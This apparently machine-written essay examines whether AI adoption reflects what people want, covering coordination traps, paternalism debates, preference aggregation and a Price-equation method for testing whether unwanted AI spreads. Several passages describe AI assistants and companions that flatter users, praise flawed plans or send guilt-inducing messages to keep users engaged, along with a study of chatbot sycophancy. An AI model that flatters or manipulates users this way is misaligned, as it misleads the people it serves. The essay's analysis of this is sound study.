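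In one of the paper's examples, b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2. Without AI, everyone works, because a worker's own half of the benefit (2.25) exceeds her effort (2). Each person gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort and barely lowers quality, so she gets about 3, and others copy her.

They stop switching when half of them use AI. By then, AI's work is worth 3.5 instead of 4.5. A user's own half of the benefit has fallen by 0.5, which cancels out the effort she saves, but her partner's half has also fallen by 0.5. The average payoff is 2.25, which is less than before AI existed. In general, whenever this version of the model settles on a mixture of human and AI work, people lose an average of mx²/2 each. No one person can recover the loss by going back to human work, because it pays no better than using AI.

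The model also includes tasks for which AI makes people better off. If b is only 3.5, nobody works without AI, because half of 3.5 is less than the effort of 2. If AI's quality also falls slowly (m = 0.4), everyone uses it and gets 3.5 − 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.6 instead of nothing. Baumann and colleagues give automated transcription as an example. They add that people who get into the habit of using AI for such tasks may then use it for work where it does harm.

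The mathematics is sound, but its relevance depends on m, which the paper doesn't estimate. AI models have so far improved even as AI-written text has spread, so other advances have outweighed any decline it caused. If developers can keep making such advances, or can filter AI-written text from their training data, AI's quality may never fall far enough to create the trap. The model shows that sensible individual choices can make everyone worse off, and it identifies the quantities someone would have to measure to find out whether they do.

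### Who is choosing?

In the experiments on schoolwork, parents made the bids, but their teenagers would have used the subscriptions. The researchers didn't ask the teenagers what they wanted. In much adoption of AI, too, one person or organisation chooses and others live with the result.

Employers are one example. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses US Census Bureau data, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Neither figure shows how many workers use AI themselves, which the same data track separately, or how many want to.

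Employers may be in a trap with each other too. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which factories installed or upgraded robots after learning that they were behind their competitors. They may have feared losing business, or they may have concluded that robots that were profitable for their competitors would be profitable for them too. Only the first explanation suggests that the factories might have preferred that none of them buy robots.

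Schools choose for pupils, often without much consultation. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed American school principals and found that AI use had spread quickly while training, guidance and policies had lagged. *Agency in the Algorithm* (Harding, Croft and colleagues, 2026) reports that schools have not meaningfully involved most parents in decisions about AI. Governments choose for people who may have even less say. If a benefits office buys AI to screen claims, a claimant can't take her claim to a different office.

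AI agents now make some purchases for people. OpenAI sells personal assistants called Dots, which can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December 2026. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once she approves. OpenAI also turns Dots on by default for organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employee may have one that neither she nor her employer asked for.

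Users often still have to approve a purchase their agent proposes. For example, *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a feature called Wallet that completes purchases within ChatGPT with the user's approval. Suppose a user asks her agent to find a writing assistant. It compares ten, shows her one, and she approves. Her approval suggests that she would rather have that assistant than buy nothing or search for herself, but it doesn't show that she prefers it to the other nine. If millions of people's agents used the same criteria, one product could take over the market even though hardly anyone had compared it with its rivals. Researchers could check whether the agents' choices match what users want by letting a random sample of users choose among several of the options without a recommendation.

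### For whom, and instead of what?

To judge a choice by any standard of preference, we have to specify who is choosing, who else the choice affects, and what the alternative is. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor. By revealed preference, the purchase is evidence that the school preferred this tutor to the others it could afford, given what other schools were doing. It isn't evidence of what the pupils prefer.

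The facts relevant to an informed preference include other people's choices. A parent may know how AI affects learning, but if she doesn't know how many of her child's classmates use it, she lacks a fact that could change her bid by $11. If she then reflects on her decision, researchers should ask her separately whether she approves of buying AI for her child and whether she approves of a school where everyone has it. If they combine the two questions, a parent who answers "no" might mean that she made a mistake, or that she did the right thing in a bad situation.

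Even idealising people's preferences doesn't remove the trap. Railton's ideal adviser considers what the actual person should seek, given her position. Each student's adviser would therefore tell her to use AI if her classmates were all using it, since 8 is better than 5. An adviser to the whole class could recommend that everyone abstain, but would also have to suggest a way to stop individual students from using AI anyway.

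The alternative people are asked to consider can affect their answers as much as who is asked. In the 2026 paper on schoolwork, 56% of parents supported banning an AI tool that solves maths problems, but only 39% supported banning one that tutors students. Parents' bids for the two tools rose by similar amounts as more teenagers used them. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 57.6% of parents in an American survey wanted schools to include materials on responsible AI use across all classes. Most parents could still prefer a school without AI, since a parent might think that no AI would be best but that if students are going to use it, someone should teach them how.

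### Adding up conflicting preferences

In the invented class, everyone prefers that nobody uses AI, so it is easy to say what the class wants. People in real groups usually disagree, and then knowing each person's preferences isn't enough to say what the group wants.

In the experiment, only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, so most of them wouldn't vote to get rid of it. But the average value was −$6, because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly, at least as measured in money. Adding up the dollar values therefore favours ending it. Dollar values reflect how much people care, which vote counts don't, but they also give more weight to people who can afford to pay more. If a single objection could block any change, Instagram would stay where it is already used and couldn't be introduced elsewhere.

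Including non-users lowers the average to −$9. An average over users alone leaves out other people whom Instagram affects, but anyone who includes non-users has to decide how much weight to give them.

With three options, a group may not even have a consistent ranking. Suppose three parents on a school committee rank the options as follows.

| Parent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
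|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No AI | AI tutor only | Any AI |
| Ben | AI tutor only | Any AI | No AI |
| Cara | Any AI | No AI | AI tutor only |

Two of the three parents prefer no AI to the tutor, two prefer the tutor to any AI, and two prefer any AI to no AI. Each parent's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like the inconsistent purchases that the axioms of revealed preference rule out.

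The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If the rule always respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then one person's preferences determine the group ranking. Adding up the money value each person puts on an option avoids this result because it uses amounts as well as rankings, but then what people can afford affects the outcome.

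The committee still has to decide. If it votes first between "no AI" and "the tutor", "no AI" wins but then loses to "any AI", so the school uses AI. If it votes first between "the tutor" and "any AI", "the tutor" wins but then loses to "no AI", so the school doesn't. The parents' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides whether the school uses AI.

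## Is it paternalistic to judge adoption by anything but actual choice?

If the school committee votes for no AI, it takes away something that some families would have chosen. That isn't necessarily paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good, and parents who want a ban to end a rat race are asking for a rule that binds themselves. A government is being paternalistic if it bans AI companions that flatter their users because it thinks the users would be better off without them. The case is less obvious when a critic only says that people don't want what they have adopted, and some economists object even to that.

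### From a gap to a ban

The argument for the ban starts with the claim that many users choose something they wouldn't endorse. To make this claim, a critic needs a standard of preference and evidence of what users would choose under it. Suppose 70 people in 100 adopt the companion, but only 45 of those 70 would still want it if they knew how often it sides with them when they are wrong. The critic can then say that the other 25 made choices that depart from their informed preferences. He is predicting what those 25 would want, and he could be wrong, but he hasn't said what they ought to do.

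To say that the companion is *bad* for those 25 people, he also has to assume that they would be better off with what they would choose if they knew the facts. Hausman thinks preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and good evidence only when people judge their own interests with the relevant facts and without distortion. In his view, satisfying a preference, even a well-informed one, doesn't in itself make someone better off. For example, a user might give up her companion because she has come to think it is unfair to her friends, and be lonelier as a result. The decision may not be good for her, even though she endorses it.

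The case for a ban needs further premises, because a ban also affects the 45 people who would keep the companion. Suppose the companion does $10 of harm a month to each of the other 25 people and gives each of the 45 $8 of benefit. A ban would then prevent $250 of harm a month but remove $360 of benefit. Even if the figures favoured a ban, its supporters would have to show that a warning wouldn't work nearly as well, and that a government may make this decision for adults.

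People can think someone's preferences need correcting without wanting anyone to enforce the correction. Infante and colleagues point out that Hausman supports correcting preferences to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, which steer people by changing how their options look. Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their choices, but that exploiting flaws in their decision-making to steer them may not.

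### The rational person inside

Infante and colleagues object to "preference purification", in which economists try to work out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and usually assume that these corrected preferences would be the same however the choice was framed. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Economists don't literally believe in this inner agent, but their method works only if people have a hidden capacity to reach consistent preferences, and psychologists have no evidence of such a capacity.

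Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who goes to a cafeteria that serves cake and fruit. He chooses whichever is at the front of the counter, and would pay a little extra for it. To find out which he really prefers, Thaler and Sunstein would ask what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues use the name SuperReasoner for someone who has these powers but is otherwise just like Joe.

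SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that the fruit was better, he would have the willpower to take it. But nobody has found a formula for weighing health against enjoyment, so his reasoning may not settle the question. If he then takes whatever is at the front because he feels drawn to it, he breaks no rule of reasoning, so his choices can be as inconsistent as Joe's without any error. Even if a rational person must settle on a ranking, SuperReasoner might have to pick one arbitrarily, and nobody could discover which one by studying Joe.

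Even with all her errors corrected, a user might likewise choose the agreeable assistant at night and the candid one when she decides a day ahead, in which case neither would be the one she "really" wants.

This objection doesn't apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they buy electricity on an expensive tariff and could get the same electricity for less. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less. By the same reasoning, a user makes a mistake if she pays $20 for an AI subscription that another shop sells for $15.

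The mistake is harder to find in Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler's experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose either a mug or money valued it at only $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. Surveys on how much money people would accept to give up chatbots resemble the selling version. They might have produced lower values if they had let people choose between a month of AI and a sum of money.

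### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden proposes judging changes by people's opportunities rather than by whether they satisfy their preferences. A person's opportunity set contains everything she could choose. By his criterion, a change benefits her if it adds options to this set without removing any, whether or not her preferences are coherent. Adding the agreeable assistant to a market that already sells the candid one is therefore an improvement. Replacing one with the other is neither better nor worse by this criterion, because neither opportunity set contains the other.

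Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* explains the idea with a 30-year-old choosing a pension. She wants a larger pension, although she can't know whether she will spend it on a world cruise, on care for dementia or on a home for stray dogs. Her financial adviser can recommend the larger pension without judging which of these would be best for her. Sugden thinks economists should advise citizens the same way, instead of telling an imaginary benevolent planner how to make them better off.

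For markets, he uses a criterion that covers groups. Roughly, any exchange of goods that a group of people could make among themselves should be open to them, unless it would leave one of them with something clearly worse than she could get anyway. A competitive market in equilibrium meets this criterion.

Suppose such a market is full of AI companions that are hard to give up, and their makers are honest about this. By Sugden's criterion, nothing is wrong, however many hours people spend with their companions, and banning the companions would take options away. If a monopolist kept a candid rival product off the market, that would count as a loss, because people could otherwise have bought it. But if the candid product disappeared because too few people would pay what it cost to supply, nobody would have blocked a trade. Sugden accepts that a person's opportunities can shrink because other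 people change what they buy. On his view, selection could leave many users with AI they regret using without the market having failed.

Sugden makes two concessions in reply to Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo's example of a hypermarket that opens near a small town. Residents might fear what shopping there would do to their preferences, but be unable to resist its prices. The shop might also change its customers' tastes, and those changes might spread to residents who never go there. Sugden admits that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people acknowledge problems of self-control. The popularity of time limits in the phone experiment suggests that he is right to concede this. He also admits that the book doesn't consider the second problem, which flattering AI might cause too. If it makes users less willing to apologise, their friends will be affected without having chosen anything.

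The pension analogy is also imperfect, because a larger pension leaves its owner free to do many things, whereas a companion that is hard to give up may make its user's other options harder to take. Sugden would still count those options as open to her. His criterion is a reasonable guide for someone deciding what to allow, but a user can't use it to judge whether she got what she wanted, and he doesn't intend it for that.

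### Can anyone correct a choice without an inner agent?

In Hausman's version of the cafeteria example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these ordinary facts as evidence that Joe prefers fruit to cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply that Joe feels this regret in front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry. If he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. In their version, Joe also cares about small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict about keeping resolutions.

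These describe two different people, and a researcher could find out which one Joe resembles by asking him, once in front of the cake and once in front of the mirror, whether he wishes he could resist it. Hausman's reading fits if Joe says yes in both places, but not if he says yes only in front of the mirror. A researcher could likewise ask a user both at night and in the morning whether she would like a lock on the agreeable assistant.

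Another way to avoid assuming an inner agent is to treat consistency as a standard for how a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming that any process in her head would produce it. Suppose a user intends to find the flaws in her business plan, believes she has to use the candid assistant to do so, and knows she is free to use it. If she still intends to use only the agreeable one, her attitudes conflict. On this account, her corrected preferences are those of a consistent version of her who is otherwise as similar to her as possible.

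This account makes sense of the idea of a mistake, but there may be several ways to remove the conflict. She could switch assistants or stop trying to find flaws in her plan. Either would make her consistent, and each may require only one change. A defender of this account could choose between them using general knowledge about what is good for people, such as that spotting a bad plan early usually helps. That may be sensible, but the evidence for the choice then comes from outside the user's own preferences.

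Bernheim defends his approach on the grounds that it corrects only people's misunderstandings about how to get what they want, and doesn't treat inconsistency itself as a mistake. Sugden agrees that leaving conflicting choices unranked doesn't assume an inner agent, but he objects to how Bernheim and his colleagues identify misunderstandings.

Sugden and the researchers disagree about the compound-interest experiment. When people failed the test, the researchers trusted the valuation based on an investment's final payout over the one based on its growth rate. Sugden argues that a growth rate and a payout are like two languages for describing the same investment. Neither is more correct, so a person's inability to translate between them doesn't show which of her valuations is wrong. He thinks the researchers mistook ignorance of financial mathematics for an error in everyday decisions.

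Bernheim replies that people care about how much they will receive and when. He suggests checking this by looking at what information people would pay for. Someone who has seen only the growth rate may pay to learn the final payout, while someone who has seen the payout may pay nothing to learn the rate. If so, people themselves treat the payout as the more useful description. This is a good answer, and it could work for AI too. If a user would pay to learn how often an assistant praises bad plans, a critic who raises that concern is not inventing it for her.

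In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) asks whether economists can correct people's choices and still defer to their views of what is good for them. She agrees that economists can't do this by appealing to hidden, fully consistent preferences. If people already had such preferences, every inconsistent choice would go against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If people would have them only in ideal conditions, the preferences may have little to do with what they care about now.

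Thoma's solution is to ask whether people's choices serve what they want from their options, such as good taste, good health or a low price. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth chooses a worse dessert over a mince pie because she wrongly thinks the pie contains meat. An economist who discounts this choice is correcting her belief about the pie while still deferring to her about what she wants from a dessert. Because desires are often vague, there may be several acceptable ways to trade them off, so Thoma would accept two conflicting choices unless there is good evidence that one is a mistake.

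Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them may depend on context as much as their choices do. That seems right about comfort and candour, since a user may well value them differently at night and in the morning. It is a weaker objection to correcting the vegetarian, who presumably doesn't want to eat meat at any time of day.

### Four principles that don't fit together

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev make the underlying conflict precise with four axioms. By "context" they mean much the same as a frame.

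| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | One option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context. If she would do so in every context, it is better. |
| Choice context-independence | She makes the same choices in every context. |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for her is the same in every context. |
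| Consumer sovereignty | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context. |

Choice context-independence is a claim about how people behave, while the others are values. If people behaved that way, normative individualism would imply the other two values. For example, a user who chose the candid assistant over the agreeable one in every context would be better off with the candid one in every context, and her choice would always match what was better for her.

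But for the user who reverses her choice overnight, consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence conflict, and normative individualism doesn't determine which to give up. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, an earlier version of this work, calls this an impossibility result. It concludes that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent ones. Economists could still identify particular mistakes, or rank options where a person's choices are consistent.

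Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest studying the problem with the tools economists use for group decisions. A user whose ranking of three kinds of AI matches Ana's in the morning, Ben's at work and Cara's in the evening has the same problem as the school committee, even though she is only one person.

The result also shows that relying on actual choice isn't neutral. An economist who accepts whatever the user chooses in each context has to make the value judgement that what is good for her changes between night and morning, just as one who looks for a single answer has to judge that at least one of her choices isn't best for her.

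### What do planners know?

Whitman and Rizzo (2021), in *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, argue that when planners find an inconsistency in someone's choices, they tend to favour the choice society approves of without showing that the other was a mistake. They think economists focus on consistency because choices are easier to observe than reasons, and compare this to looking for lost keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. In their example, someone has no consistent ranking of pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti but definitely prefers all three to sushi. She may not think ranking the three is worth the effort, and that isn't irrational. Oliver, in *On choice inconsistency*, similarly argues that a planner can't know all the desires behind a person's choices, and so can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is wrong.

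Some readers objected that Whitman and Rizzo's broad idea of rationality makes it impossible for anyone to choose badly, and that no evidence could refute it. If so, it would have the same defect as an idealised preference that a critic can adjust after every result. Whitman and Rizzo answer that they are agnostic, since failing to prove a choice mistaken doesn't prove it right. They also say that their approach, like the theory of evolution, generates testable hypotheses, and that they would abandon the approach if those hypotheses stopped succeeding.

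More usefully, they suggest two forms that real irrationality might take. A person's conflicting impulses might undermine each other because she never considers them together. Someone who subscribes to an AI companion every night and cancels every morning, paying a fee each time, gets neither steady company nor freedom from it. A series of reasonable decisions might also lead to a dead end, as when an addiction weakens a person's ability to weigh pros and cons. A researcher could look for both patterns in AI users without assuming that inconsistency is always a mistake.

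### Why do people restrict other people's choices?

Planners might still do well if they restricted only choices that people would want help to avoid. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. Participants called choice architects decided which options other people could choose from, such as a smaller payment soon or a larger one later. The choice architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, believing that removing them helped the choosers, even though they could have given advice instead.

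*Projective Paternalism*, an earlier version of the paper, describes several possible motives that the experiment compared. A choice architect might act like a well-informed social planner. She might remove options that she wishes she could resist herself, assuming that other people have the same weakness. Or she might want other people to live up to her own ideals. The last motive best explained what participants did. They removed impatient options even when all the payments were in the future, so they weren't just protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash. Their choices in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

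Decisions about dated payments are very different from decisions about AI companions, and the motives may differ too. But the result is a good reason not to treat a critic's sincerity as evidence that he is right. Someone who wants to ban flattering companions may sincerely believe he is helping their users while holding those users to an ideal of candour they don't share.

### Safeguards for the person judging

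A critic can reduce this risk by asking about the user's goals before telling her what he thinks of the product, and then judging her choice against those goals. If she wants company in the evenings, he can check whether the companion makes her less lonely. If he thinks she should want personal growth instead, he is disagreeing with her goal, and he should say so rather than present personal growth as what she really wants.

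He should also disclose the facts behind his judgement, including how the product influences her. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, on which we can take a choice at face value only if the person knows about any irrelevant features that affect it. Suppose a companion sends a sad message whenever its user is about to log off. She might not have noticed that she stays longer when it does. *The view from Manywhere* (2024) goes further, and counts a situation as better if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face a choice. By that criterion, showing the user what she chose at night alongside what she chose in the morning would help, without telling her which to prefer. But knowing about an influence doesn't always free her from it, as many people have found when trying to quit smoking.

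Someone whose choice is judged mistaken also needs a chance to reject the correction. Sugden argues that anyone who recommends a policy to citizens as a remedy for their errors must first get them to acknowledge the errors. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably welcome a regulator who makes companies display the most important clauses. He contrasts this with rules that force manufacturers to make more efficient cars, which Sunstein defends partly on the grounds that buyers give too little thought to fuel costs. Sugden asks whether the buyers agree. If they don't, the argument can't persuade them that the rules serve their interests.

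If a user has seen the evidence about her AI companion and still wants it, the critic should therefore count her as endorsing it. The drawback of this safeguard is that a user whom an AI has drawn into a conspiracy theory might reject any correction, and the critic would then have to count her as satisfied. He can still say that her belief is false and that acting on it is hurting her. But if he wants someone to intervene, he should admit that he is overriding her judgement for her own good, and defend doing so.

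Finally, the critic should look just as hard for people who would be better off adopting AI as for those who would be better off without it. Suppose that, if they knew the facts, 25 of the 70 people who adopted the companion would drop it and 10 of the 30 who didn't would take it up. Then 55 people in 100 would endorse having it, and the gap between adoption and endorsement would be 15 points. A critic who questioned only the adopters would report a gap of 25 points, and could never have found that too few people had adopted it.

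Someone who is hard of hearing might refuse to use AI captions at work because she wrongly believes her employer can read them. If 20 people in 100 use the captions, and 50 would use them if they knew who could read them, then actual use is 30 percentage points lower than informed use.

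## How can a claim that unwanted AI spreads be tested?

The claim that unwanted AI is spreading is a selection claim. It implies that people move, on average, from systems they would endorse to systems they wouldn't. A gap between actual and informed use at one moment doesn't show such a change. In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that shows what must be true for it to happen.

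The equation can be applied to more than genes. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) cites Price's view that selection can apply to collections of inanimate objects. It lists four things researchers need to measure selection: an earlier population, a later one, each member's value for some trait, and a record of which earlier member each later one came from. For AI, these could be the assistants people used in January, the ones they used in July, how many users endorse each, and which January assistant each July one continues.

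### Selection as a covariance

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Applied to assistants, and assuming that each person uses only one, the symbols have these meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| qᵢ | Assistant i's share of all users at the start |
| wᵢ | Its growth: users at the end divided by users at the start |
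| zᵢ | Its endorsement: the share of its users who would approve of using it under a stated standard |
| w̄, z̄ | Average growth and average endorsement, weighted by q |
| Δzᵢ, Δz̄ | The change in assistant i's endorsement, and in average endorsement |
| Cov(w, z) | The covariance of growth and endorsement: the sum of qᵢwᵢzᵢ, minus w̄z̄ |
| E(wΔz) | The sum of qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ |

The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is the part of the change that comes from some assistants growing faster than others. It is negative when faster-growing assistants tend to have lower endorsement. The change term, E(wΔz)/w̄, covers the rest.

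In a constructed example, three assistants compete, and the standard is informed preference.

| Assistant | Share at start (q) | Growth (w) | Endorsement (z) | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Candid | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.08 |

Average growth is 0.6 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 1, so the total number of users stays the same. Average endorsement starts at 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.54. The covariance is

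(0.4 × 1.5 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) − (1 × 0.54) = 0.488 − 0.54 = −0.052.

If each assistant's endorsement stays the same, average endorsement falls from 54% to 48.8%. The share of users who have an assistant they wouldn't approve of if they knew the facts therefore rises from 46% to about 51%.

If someone has no separate measure of what users want and treats growth itself as endorsement, then z = w. The covariance of growth with itself is its variance, which in the example is 1.188 − 1 = 0.188. Because a variance can't be negative, selection could never reduce endorsement on this measure, even if every user hated the assistant that won. The same algebra underlies the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is empty.

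When researchers measure endorsement independently, the result can either support or contradict the claim that unwanted AI spreads. For example, if the agreeable and candid assistants swapped growth rates, average endorsement would rise from 54% to about 60%.

Some biologists have criticized the Price equation as a tautology too. Frank quotes a comparison with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but unhelpful. Frank himself had earlier called the equation a "mathematical tautology", but he thinks it is still useful because rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal something about it. Both sides agree that no data could refute the equation, though data can refute a prediction about the sign or size of the covariance.

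### What else changes in the meantime?

*The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) gives the intuitive reading of a negative covariance, that the average will fall. This is right only if the change term doesn't outweigh the covariance. Suppose the agreeable assistant's maker fixes some of its worst habits in the spring, and its endorsement rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The change term is then 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.06. Selection still works against what users would endorse, but the change term outweighs it, so average endorsement rises slightly, to 54.8%.

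The same 0.06 would appear if the assistant stayed the same and its users got used to it, or if the people who joined in the spring suited it better than its existing users did. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep a copy of the January version and ask the same people about both versions in July.

The equation in this form works only if every July assistant continues a January one, so new products complicate it. Suppose an entirely new assistant has 20% of users by July, and 80% of them endorse it. Average endorsement is then 0.8 × 48.8% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 55%, although it fell among the original three. Ignoring new products would be a serious mistake in this market. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. They found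 that newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of the share that a leading version loses in its first year.

### Did the trait cause the growth?

A negative covariance shows that assistants with lower endorsement grew faster, but not why. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference in 1984 with a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls because of their size and not their color.

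The agreeable assistant may likewise have spread because a phone maker preinstalled it, because it was free, or because it was better at arithmetic. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which selection is a matter of degree and depends partly on how much an individual's success is due to its own characteristics rather than to accident. An assistant that spread because of a deal with a phone maker would be a weak case of selection. Its spread could still leave more people with AI they wouldn't endorse, but making assistants less agreeable wouldn't solve that problem.

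Adding more assistants to the data doesn't solve this by itself. As Frank notes, the covariance equals the variance of z multiplied by the slope of a regression of growth on z. In the example, the variance is 0.0144 and the slope is about −3.6, so an assistant with 10 points more endorsement has a growth figure about 0.36 lower. Like any regression slope, this one can be confounded by other differences between the assistants. If the candid assistants are also the expensive ones, the slope may mostly reflect price.

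### Making a vague claim testable

Hendrycks's forecast is almost impossible to test if it is shortened to "markets favour AI that undermines us", because any harmful product that sells well seems to support it, and a believer can treat any harmless one as an exception.

Boudry and Friederich describe a more specific prediction by some early critics of nuclear power, who expected competition between energy providers to erode safety standards and make serious accidents more likely. Instead, nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated. The critics could be shown to be wrong because they had predicted something measurable.

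To test the claim about AI, someone has to settle seven things before seeing any results.

| What to settle | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Trait | How many of 200 flawed business plans the assistant praises |
| Population | The ten assistants with the most American users on 1 January, with updates counted as the same assistant |
| Chooser | Adults who chose their own main assistant, not those whose employer or school chose it |
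| Standard | Informed preference, given each assistant's results on the 200 plans and on a test of general usefulness |
| Elicitation | In January, a random sample of each assistant's users see the results and choose one assistant to have free for three months |
| Time | Growth in the number of people using it as their main assistant, from January to July |
| Refuting result | Assistants that praise more flawed plans don't grow faster, or the selection term is a fall of less than one percentage point |

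The claim then becomes that, among these ten assistants, those that praise flawed plans more often will grow faster between January and July, and that the shift in users will reduce average informed endorsement by at least one percentage point. This is much narrower than the original claim. Supporters of the original might object that it leaves out AI companions and military AI, but they can write a separate claim for each.

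The choices of population and time affect each other. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share of revenue typically halves within twelve weeks, and that about 4% of it is left after a year. A researcher who followed individual versions for a year would therefore find that nearly all had failed, including those whose developers had moved customers to a successor.

The way a survey measures users' preferences can also change the ranking. *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026), from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), describes a survey of 2,711 American adults. ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026) scores Google's Gemini highest, at 76 out of 100, with ChatGPT and Claude both at 73. But TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports a YouGov survey of current and former users, conducted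 between March and July 2026, in which Claude came first with a net score of 56.2 and Gemini scored 46.5. Someone who chose between these surveys after seeing the results could make either Google's or Anthropic's growth look better deserved.

"Undermines us" could also mean harm rather than a lack of endorsement, in which case z should measure harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used AI companions more intensively tended to keep using them, and that continued use was associated with lower well-being later, after accounting for earlier well-being. The links were weak, and something else could explain them because the study didn't assign people to use companions. Users may also endorse a companion that does them some harm, so evidence that harmful AI is spreading isn't necessarily evidence that unwanted AI is spreading.

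### An experiment and its rivals

A company could test whether agreeableness itself causes growth by making two settings of the same model that differ only in how readily they praise. It would randomly assign 1,000 new users to each setting, at the same price and under the same name, and count how many still used it six months later. A separate random sample of users would see how each setting had handled flawed plans and then choose one to keep. The samples would be separate because seeing this information might affect how long people stay.

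Suppose that 600 users stay with the agreeable setting and 500 with the candid one, and that informed endorsement is 45% for the agreeable setting and 60% for the candid one. Average growth is 0.55, and the selection term is

(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.55 × 0.525) / 0.55 ≈ −0.007.

Average endorsement falls from 52.5% to 51.8%. The critic expected a fall, but this one is smaller than the one point that the rewritten claim requires. But if the agreeable setting kept the same relative advantage for ten such periods, average endorsement would fall to about 47%. A critic who expects slow change should therefore ask for a longer test at the start, not after six months of disappointing results.

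Random assignment rules out price, brand and preinstallation as explanations, but others remain:

- The agreeable setting may be more useful as well as more flattering, for example because encouragement helps people finish their work. Researchers could compare how much users get done.
- Users may stay out of habit. A prompt offering both settings after three months would show how many really prefer theirs.
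- People may choose the candid setting to please the researchers. As in the light-bulb experiment, some of them could also see evidence on the other side.
- Users may stay because their friends or classmates do. Researchers could assign whole schools or workplaces to one setting.
- The difference may be due to chance, which a larger trial would make less likely.

### The closest test so far

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim about markets. Each of its 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much money to save for a week. After saying which way they were leaning, participants made some decisions without help, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

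The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations relative to no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected it to drive people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot, for which 77% of considerations were supportive, had no clear effect in either direction.

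Conlon and Schwardmann then looked for market forces that might make AI more sycophantic or its effects worse. On the demand side, participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again, which is only weak evidence by itself. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. On the supply side, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind leading products in September 2026, and found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. They also found no sign that people were more eager to consult AI on the decisions where it did less to bring them together, and frequent AI users were, if anything, less easily misled.

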